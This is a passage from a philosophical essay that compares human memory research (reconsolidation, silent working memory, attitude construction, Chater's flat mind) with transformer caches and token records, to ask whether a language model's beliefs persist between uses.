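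The researchers trained the system only on numbers divisible by three, so the first digit helped to predict the second. After a 4, for example, the second digit had to be 2, 5 or 8. The researchers counted digits as reliably recognisable if a classifier identified them correctly at least 80% of the time. Without the transformer, the system met this standard only when the program had deleted no more than 25% of the code. With the transformer, it met the standard with up to 62% deleted, for numbers that followed the rule. It also did well on valid numbers left out of training. The restored digits were more typical than the originals, much as Bartlett's participants made the folk tale more conventional.

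The experiment shows that general knowledge can make up for much missing information. It is less convincing as evidence that the traces represented nothing. At 62% deletion, accuracy without the transformer was about 33 points lower, or about 47%. Guessing among ten digits would give 10%, so the trace still contained considerable information about the digit even though it failed the 80% standard.

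A token record is almost the reverse of a minimal trace, because it consists of meaningful words and, in the case of the date, the model's earlier processing didn't produce them. A cache with some entries evicted is more like a minimal trace. Its remaining numbers come from the model's first reading, and the network has to fill the gaps with its general knowledge.

### Whether recall changes the trace

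Karim Nader, Glenn Schafe and Joseph LeDoux reported in 2000 that retrieving a memory can make it vulnerable again. They paired a tone with a foot shock, which normally makes rats freeze when they next hear the tone. A day later they played the tone without a shock to reactivate the memory. They then immediately infused the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, with anisomycin, a drug that stops cells from making new proteins. When the rats heard the tone the next day, they froze much less than untreated rats.

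The drug had no such effect on rats that hadn't heard the reminder, so the drug alone didn't erase the fear memory. It also had no such effect when the researchers gave it six hours after the reminder. Treated rats still froze normally a few hours after the infusion but had lost the response by the next day. The researchers concluded that a reactivated memory becomes unstable and that the brain has to make new proteins to store it again, a process called reconsolidation.

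Later experiments found that strongly trained or older memories often resisted the treatment, and that a reminder doesn't always make a memory unstable. In some studies the lost memory came back, which suggests that a drug can block access to a memory without destroying it. Laura Luyten and colleagues (2021) tested several drugs, including anisomycin, in a series of experiments on rats and found no memory loss. This wasn't an exact repetition of the original experiment, because they injected the drugs into the body rather than directly into the amygdala.

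The evidence in people is weaker. A well-known 2003 study reported that people who practised a sequence of finger movements remembered it less well if they recalled it just before learning a new one. Tom Hardwicke, Mahdi Taqi and David Shanks (2016) repeated the experiment four times and never found this impairment. In three further experiments with sequences similar to phone numbers, recalling the old sequence seemed to protect it.

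If reconsolidation ever occurs, retrieval sometimes changes a memory trace, but the trace can still persist. A reconsolidated memory depends on the state before it, as a refreshed bit in a computer's main memory does. Martin and Deutscher's third condition allows for such a series of states. When a network recomputes its cache, by contrast, it doesn't use the old keys and values. So human memory can be reconstructive and changeable and still have the causal continuity that recomputation lacks.

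### People and transformers compared

| | A person | A model with its cache | A model that has only the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| How exact is the record? | Incomplete, and often mixed with other experiences | Exact, unless the software compresses it or removes entries | Word for word, unless someone edits or shortens it |
| Does retrieval alter the record? | Sometimes, though researchers dispute how often | No, it only adds new entries | No, though the model's reply joins the record |
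| Has the system that rebuilds the memory changed meanwhile? | Yes, the brain keeps learning | No | No, unless the provider replaces the model |
| Does the record lie inside the system? | Yes, mostly in the brain | Yes, in the memory that the network uses as it runs | It lies outside the network and comes in as input |

The token record is more accurate than any human memory of a conversation, but accuracy doesn't make it the model's memory. A woman's vague recollection of the announcement is hers because her own experience produced it. The model's record would contain the same sentence even if the model had never processed it.

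Sutton and Windhorst cite research by Michael Ross and colleagues on how people's present views shape their recollections. People who want to see themselves as consistent remember their past as more like the present than it was, while people who want to see improvement exaggerate the difference. In a transformer, causal masking prevents later text from changing the keys and values at "Thursday", though later text can still affect how the model uses the date in its answer.

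How much the last row matters depends on how broadly one defines memory. Robert Rupert objects that philosophers who count notebooks as memory define it too broadly, since psychologists have found specific features of biological memory that a notebook probably lacks. Sutton and Windhorst answer that Martin and Deutscher deliberately left room for creatures who remember by other means. Martin and Deutscher's condition concerns how a record relates to an earlier experience and what the record does during recall, so a cache in a data centre can count as memory, but not every document a model can read does.

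Sutton and Windhorst also discuss shared remembering, with the example of a couple trying to recall the shows they saw on their honeymoon some 50 years earlier. The wife can't think of a title but remembers that John Hanson was in one of the shows, and her husband then names it as *Desert Song*. Sutton and Windhorst count this as remembering because both people contribute partial traces of their own experience. If the user and the model go over the morning's plans together after lunch, the user still has such traces, but the model has only the transcript unless the server has kept the cache.

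## What holds a human belief between uses

People who think that a model's belief persists can use the research on human memory to argue that models deserve the same treatment as people. Their parity argument has three premises:

1. When a person uses a belief, her brain rebuilds it from stored material.
2. She still holds the belief between uses.
3. A language model also rebuilds its belief from stored material, and no difference between the two kinds of storage matters here.

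Recomputing a model's state from the text therefore doesn't prevent its belief from persisting between uses. Someone could accept this and still deny that the model believes anything between uses, for instance because they doubt that language models have beliefs at all.

The first premise is hard to deny over a day or a week. Surgeons who repair the aorta, the main artery from the heart, sometimes cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops. Most of these patients wake up still knowing what they knew before, so the brain's structure must have held whatever they needed to recover that knowledge. Neuroscientists generally look for this storage in synapses, the connections between neurons, whose strength changes with learning. It is less clear whether the brain holds information for a few seconds through continued activity or stores it without that activity.

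### Working memory without steady firing

Working memory keeps a small amount of information ready for use, such as a phone number one is about to dial. In the 1970s researchers found neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that kept firing after a cue had disappeared, and this firing became the standard explanation. Gianluigi Mongillo, Omri Barak and Misha Tsodyks offered an alternative in "Synaptic Theory of Working Memory" (2008). When a neuron fires, calcium builds up in its outgoing synapses and makes them release a larger share of their transmitter, the chemical that carries the signal, at the next spike. Firing also uses up transmitter, but the supply recovers much faster than the calcium clears. In their model,

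$$\frac{du}{dt}=\frac{U-u}{\tau_F}+U(1-u)\sum_k\delta(t-t_k),\qquad \frac{dx}{dt}=\frac{1-x}{\tau_D}-u\,x\sum_k\delta(t-t_k)$$

Here *u* is the share of the available transmitter that a spike releases, and *x* is the fraction available. The sums produce a jump at each spike time *t*ₖ. The strength of the synapse is proportional to *ux*. The resting value *U* is 0.2, and the recovery times are 1.5 seconds for *u* and 0.2 seconds for *x*.

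If a burst of firing raises *u* to 0.8 and the neurons then fall silent, *u* drops to 0.42 after 1.5 seconds and 0.28 after three. For the first second or two, the synapses among the neurons that represent the remembered item are stronger than the others, so a general input to the whole network can make those neurons fire again, which renews the calcium. The network can therefore hold an item with occasional bursts, and only the synapses hold it between bursts.

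This mechanism strengthens all of an active neuron's outgoing synapses, whichever neurons they lead to. Fiebig and Lansner (2017) point out in *A Spiking Working Memory Model Based on Hebbian Short-Term Potentiation* that the mechanism can't explain how people store new associations, such as the one between this meeting and Thursday. They propose a fast form of Hebbian learning, in which a synapse grows stronger when the neurons at both ends are active together.

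Wolff, Jochim and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic hidden states underlying working-memory-guided behavior*, looked for silent storage in people. They compared their method to sonar, which locates a hidden object by its echo. Thirty participants saw two striped patterns at different angles, and then a cue showed which one they would have to remember. About a second later, the researchers flashed a bright, irrelevant image and recorded the brain's response with electrodes on the scalp (EEG). The flash was the same on every trial, but from the response the researchers could tell the angle of the pattern participants had to remember, and they found no trace of the other pattern.

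In a second experiment, 19 participants remembered both patterns, knowing which would be tested first. While they waited, the angle of the other pattern disappeared from the ongoing EEG, but the response to the flash still revealed it. That response did not resemble their brain activity when they first saw the patterns. A third experiment, with 20 people, found no evidence that the flash helped them remember. The flash seemed to expose a stored state without bringing the memory back into use.

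The argument for silent storage depends on the researchers having missed no activity. Barbosa, Lozano-Soldevilla and Compte (2021), in *Pinging the brain with visual impulses reveals electrically active, not activity-silent, working memories*, reanalysed the same recordings. They used the strength of the alpha rhythm (about ten cycles a second) instead of the raw voltage, and found the angle of the unattended pattern before the flash. When they pooled all the trials, the result from the raw voltage came close to statistical significance (*p* = 0.06).

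Barbosa and colleagues suggested that the flash might simply make an existing signal clearer by reducing the variation between trials. In a simulated network with silent storage, variation increased after the flash, but in the recordings it decreased. They did find more variation in another study, which used magnetic pulses instead of flashes, so they think silent storage may explain those results.

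Weng, Borst and Akyürek, one of whom was a co-author of Wolff's, replied in *Sustained alpha oscillations serve attentional prioritization in working memory, not maintenance* (2026). They tested 28 people with delays of one or three seconds and found that the alpha rhythm tracked only the pattern that participants expected to need first. They concluded that the rhythm reflects attention and that the other pattern was stored silently. But their evidence for silent storage was also a failure to detect a signal, and Barbosa and colleagues had shown that an EEG can easily miss weak signals.

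*Maintenance of color memoranda in activity-quiescent working memory states* (2024) reports that the response to the flash also revealed the colour that participants no longer needed, although the alpha rhythm had shown no sign of it. If the brain can silently keep an item that a person no longer needs, silent storage alone doesn't show that the person still relies on it.

### Recordings from inside the brain

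Recordings from inside the brain are more direct. In *Intermittent rate coding and cue-specific ensembles support working memory* (2024), Panichello, Jonikaitis and colleagues recorded from hundreds of prefrontal neurons at once while three monkeys remembered the position of a briefly flashed cue for about a second and a half. Averaged over many trials, the neurons' firing reflected the cue's position throughout the delay. On single trials, the firing switched between "On" periods of about 0.19 seconds and "Off" periods of about 0.15 seconds. The cue's position explained 8.2% of the variation in a neuron's firing rate during On periods and 0.7% during Off periods.

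Panichello and colleagues then looked at which pairs of neurons tended to fire within ten milliseconds of each other. These pairs differed with the remembered position even during Off periods, which suggests that the connections kept information that the firing rates had lost. They inferred the connections from the timing of spikes and did not measure the synapses. They concluded that bursts of firing and synaptic storage work together. MIT News reported that, among artificial networks trained on a working memory task, those with short-term synaptic changes matched an animal's brain activity better than those without.

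Mozumder, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance* that firing persists while a memory is held, but that different neurons fire at different times. They recorded from two monkeys and added up the spikes of all the neurons at a site. In one trial with 253 units (single neurons or small clusters), total firing was significantly above its earlier level in 57 of 60 successive 50-millisecond slices. Across their recordings, they found no more silent periods than chance would produce.

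They also found that information about the position fluctuated. During Off periods, the neurons' preference for particular positions weakened by about 78%, and these periods were linked to errors. So the two groups partly agree. Total firing can remain high while the information in it drops, and Mozumder and colleagues accept that synaptic changes may help to maintain the memory through Off periods, though less effectively than firing.

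Neural firing that continues through a delay doesn't necessarily carry the memory. In *Intrinsic cellular persistent firing sustains hippocampal spatial representations during working memory*, Saber Marouf, Reboreda and colleagues (2026) reduced such firing in mice by suppressing an ion channel in the hippocampus. These mice chose the correct arm of a maze about 60% of the time, compared with about 80% for untreated mice. But the firing mostly represented where the mouse was, not what it had to remember.

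Karabay, Wolff and colleagues (2025) note in *Behaviorally Irrelevant Feature Matching Increases Neural and Behavioral Working Memory Readout* that researchers still disagree about why a flash reveals a memory. The parity argument does not depend on how this dispute is resolved, because all these experiments concern delays of a few seconds. No one in this debate proposes that a person remembers on Monday that there is a meeting on Thursday by having neurons fire continuously until then.

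### Synapses, cached keys and the text

If silent storage exists, it resembles the KV cache in that earlier processing leaves it behind, it does nothing by itself, and it changes the response to the next input. Mathematically they are even closer. Without the exponential and the division that make the attention weights add up to 1, an attention head's output for a query *q* would be

$$o=\sum_i v_i\,(k_i\cdot q)=\Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}\Big)q=Mq$$

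The matrix *M* acts like a table of connection strengths. Each new token adds the product of its value and key to it, much as Hebbian learning strengthens a synapse when both neurons are active. In the example with invented numbers, the key (1, 1) and the value (2, 2) at "Thursday" add 2 to each of the four cells. The query (2, 0) at "plan" then retrieves (4, 4), twice the stored value. Imanol Schlag, Kazuki Irie and Jürgen Schmidhuber described this equivalence in 2021. Ordinary attention includes the exponential, so no single table of this kind can replace its cache, but the cache still works rather like a temporary change to the network's connections.

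The synaptic change in Mongillo's model fades within seconds unless new firing renews it, while a transformer's cached keys and values stay unchanged until the server deletes them.

Mongillo's model contains nothing like the token record. Once the synapses have returned to their resting strength, the network has no copy of the original input to process again. The token record is more like an email that a person can reread. The Gershman Lab's textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* defines memory broadly, as "computationally accessible information about the past". That could cover both the email and the synapses, so we can't use it to tell which of them holds a belief.

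### Attitudes stored or made on the spot

Social psychologists have had a similar dispute about attitudes, meaning people's evaluations of things. Norbert Schwarz argues that people construct an attitude when someone asks for it, from whatever comes to mind. In 1988 Fritz Strack, Leonard Martin and Schwarz asked students how happy they were with their lives and how often they went on dates. The answers were almost unrelated when the question about life came first, with a correlation of −0.12, but the correlation was 0.66 when the question about dating came first. Answering the dating question first had apparently given the students material for judging their lives. If they had been reporting a stored level of satisfaction, the order should have made little difference. In a 2005 review of similar studies, Ulrich Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi found that question order usually has a much smaller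 effect.

Russell Fazio thinks many attitudes are stored associations between a thing and an evaluation. In a 1986 experiment, he and his colleagues timed how quickly participants judged various things good or bad. They then showed the name of one of these things, followed 0.3 seconds later by an adjective, and asked whether the adjective was positive or negative. Someone who dislikes cockroaches should recognise "disgusting" as negative sooner after seeing the word "cockroach". Participants did respond faster when the two evaluations matched, but only for things they had judged quickly before. The effect disappeared when the gap was one second. Fazio concluded that the name had automatically activated a stored evaluation.

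The brain might also construct an evaluation within 0.3 seconds. In 2002 Kimberly Duckworth and colleagues found a similar effect with stimuli that participants had never seen before, so they could not have stored an attitude to them. A quick answer therefore doesn't show that someone already had the belief, which is Audi's difficulty again. Schwarz and Fazio disagree less than they first appear to, because Schwarz can accept that people construct similar attitudes from similar stored knowledge, and Fazio accepts that people construct an attitude when they have no strong association to retrieve.

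Construction explains a belief about the date of a meeting much less easily than a judgment of life satisfaction. The question of how satisfied people are with their lives has no single correct answer, and they have to weigh many considerations to answer it. But a woman who knows that the meeting is on Thursday will say "Thursday" whatever question came before.

### Chater's flat mind

Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist at Warwick Business School, denies that people have standing beliefs. Blackmore and Troscianko (2018), in *Out with folk psychology, in with what?*, summarise his book *The Mind Is Flat* (2018) as arguing that "there are no mental depths to plumb". According to a Royal Holloway talk announcement, *Professor Nick Chater, University of Warwick*, Chater thinks the brain improvises ideas and motives in the moment, which is why political beliefs that seem firm are often inconsistent.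 Collins, in *Nick Chater’s The Mind is Flat*, quotes the book's most extreme statement, that nobody has ever been "guided by inner beliefs or desires", any more than by evil spirits.

In an example Chater uses, a computer tracks a reader's eyes and fills the page with Xs except for the word she is looking at, yet she still has the impression of a full page of text. She finds a word wherever she looks, so she assumes that all the words were there. Chater argues that people make the same mistake about their own minds. Whenever they ask themselves what they think, an answer appears so quickly that they assume it was already there.

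Chater also relies on experiments in which people defend choices they never made. Before Sweden's 2010 election, Lars Hall and colleagues asked voters about political issues and secretly changed some of their answers to the opposite side. The voters noticed at most 22% of the changes, and many gave reasons for opinions they had not expressed.

Reviewers of Chater's *The Mind is Flat* admired its evidence more than its conclusion. The Guardian's reviewer, quoted on Book Marks, called the book superb on the science but found its inferences "highly polemical and speculative". Blackmore and Troscianko loved the shorter first part, on how people misjudge their perception, emotions and decisions, but were much less enthusiastic about the second. Bekinschtein, in a review also titled *The Mind Is Flat*, disagrees with Chater and holds that memories form his own desires and that unconscious biases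 make him who he is.

Bekinschtein states a conviction more than an argument, but it points to a real gap. If a woman improvises the date every time someone asks and always gets "Thursday", something must have kept the information. Chater doesn't deny this. In the book, he describes past thoughts as leaving traces that serve as precedents for later ones, much as earlier cases guide a judge. So the disagreement is partly about whether such a trace should be called a belief. Chater's refusal to call it one has some appeal for vague political opinions, since the same traces might support opposite answers. It has much less appeal for the date, because the trace reliably leads to one answer, which the woman can adapt to many different tasks.

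The page of Xs is also a poor model of a mind without storage. The reader finds the right word at each point because the computer has stored the whole text, so her experience shows only that the text doesn't have to be in her head.

### Running the argument backwards

The parity argument starts from the claim that people have standing beliefs and infers that rebuilding a belief is compatible with having it between uses. A critic can agree that people and models both rebuild their beliefs, but argue that a belief which has to be rebuilt doesn't stand between uses, so people have no standing beliefs either. Both inferences are valid and share the premise about human memory, so the choice between them depends on whether we should be more confident that people have standing beliefs or that a rebuilt belief doesn't stand between uses.

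Most people are more confident that they have standing beliefs than that the critic's philosophical principle about rebuilding is true. Suppose two colleagues are asleep, and only one of them has heard that the meeting has moved to Thursday. If nobody has standing beliefs, neither colleague believes that it has, and we need another word for what the informed one has. We would soon use that word in all the ways we now use "belief". If the principle implies that nobody has standing beliefs, it seems more reasonable to reject the principle.

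But rejecting the principle doesn't require counting every rebuilt state as a standing belief. A woman who has worked out that 391 isn't prime, because it is 17 × 23, may forget the result and recover it by repeating the calculation. Between forgetting and recalculating, she has only what Audi calls a disposition to believe it.

The second premise of the parity argument is therefore true when a person rebuilds a belief from what her earlier thinking left behind, and doubtful when she has to work it out afresh. A model that still has its cache is in the first case. Once the cache has expired, the model is closer to the second, although the record states the date outright. Supporters who want to extend the argument to a model without its cache have to show that the remaining differences between human storage and a text record don't matter.

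### Learning, ownership and integration

A model's weights stay fixed throughout a conversation, and so do the keys and values it has already computed. This is one proposed difference from people, in whom learning keeps changing what is stored, but it matters little. After brain surgery in 1953, the patient Henry Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories, yet he still knew much of what he had learned before, and nobody would say he had stopped believing it. A belief seems to need storage that learning has changed in the past, but that storage doesn't have to keep changing. Within a conversation, the cache of keys and values arguably meets this requirement, but the user's own sentence in the record doesn't.

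In people, the storage is also part of the believer. Proteins in a synapse last only days or weeks, so the brain has to keep replacing them to preserve a memory for years. The model does nothing to preserve its token record, which the provider stores like any other file. This difference matters less if the believer is one of Chalmers's threads, which include the record. But the parity argument gives no reason to choose a thread over the network as the believer, so anyone who applies it to a belief rebuilt from text has to defend that choice separately.

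The most informative difference is integration with other beliefs. In "Beliefs and Subdoxastic States" (1978), Stephen Stich used this integration to distinguish beliefs from other states that carry information. The visual system uses information about the angle between the eyes to judge distance, but a person can't use that information to reason about anything else. Her belief about the meeting, however, can combine with almost anything else she knows, such as the time of her dentist's appointment.

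People integrate their beliefs only partly. The philosopher David Lewis reported that he once thought Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and the two were roughly parallel. He had never put the three beliefs together. Models can also fail to integrate facts stored in their weights. Lukas Berglund and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases but could name the celebrity from the parent in only 33%. When such a fact is in the prompt, models can usually use it in either direction. So when a model uses a fact from the conversation, that fact can be better integrated than one in its weights.

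Between uses, integration depends on the cache, because only the cache can hold conclusions the model never wrote down. A person can keep conclusions she never mentioned, and these are part of what makes a belief hard to remove. In 1994 Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave people reports of a warehouse fire that first suggested paint and gas cylinders had been stored in a closet, and later said the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still mentioned the paint and gas when they explained the fire. A model that keeps its cache might make a similar mistake after a correction, but one that recomputes its state after the user deletes a false statement keeps none of the unwritten conclusions it drew from it.
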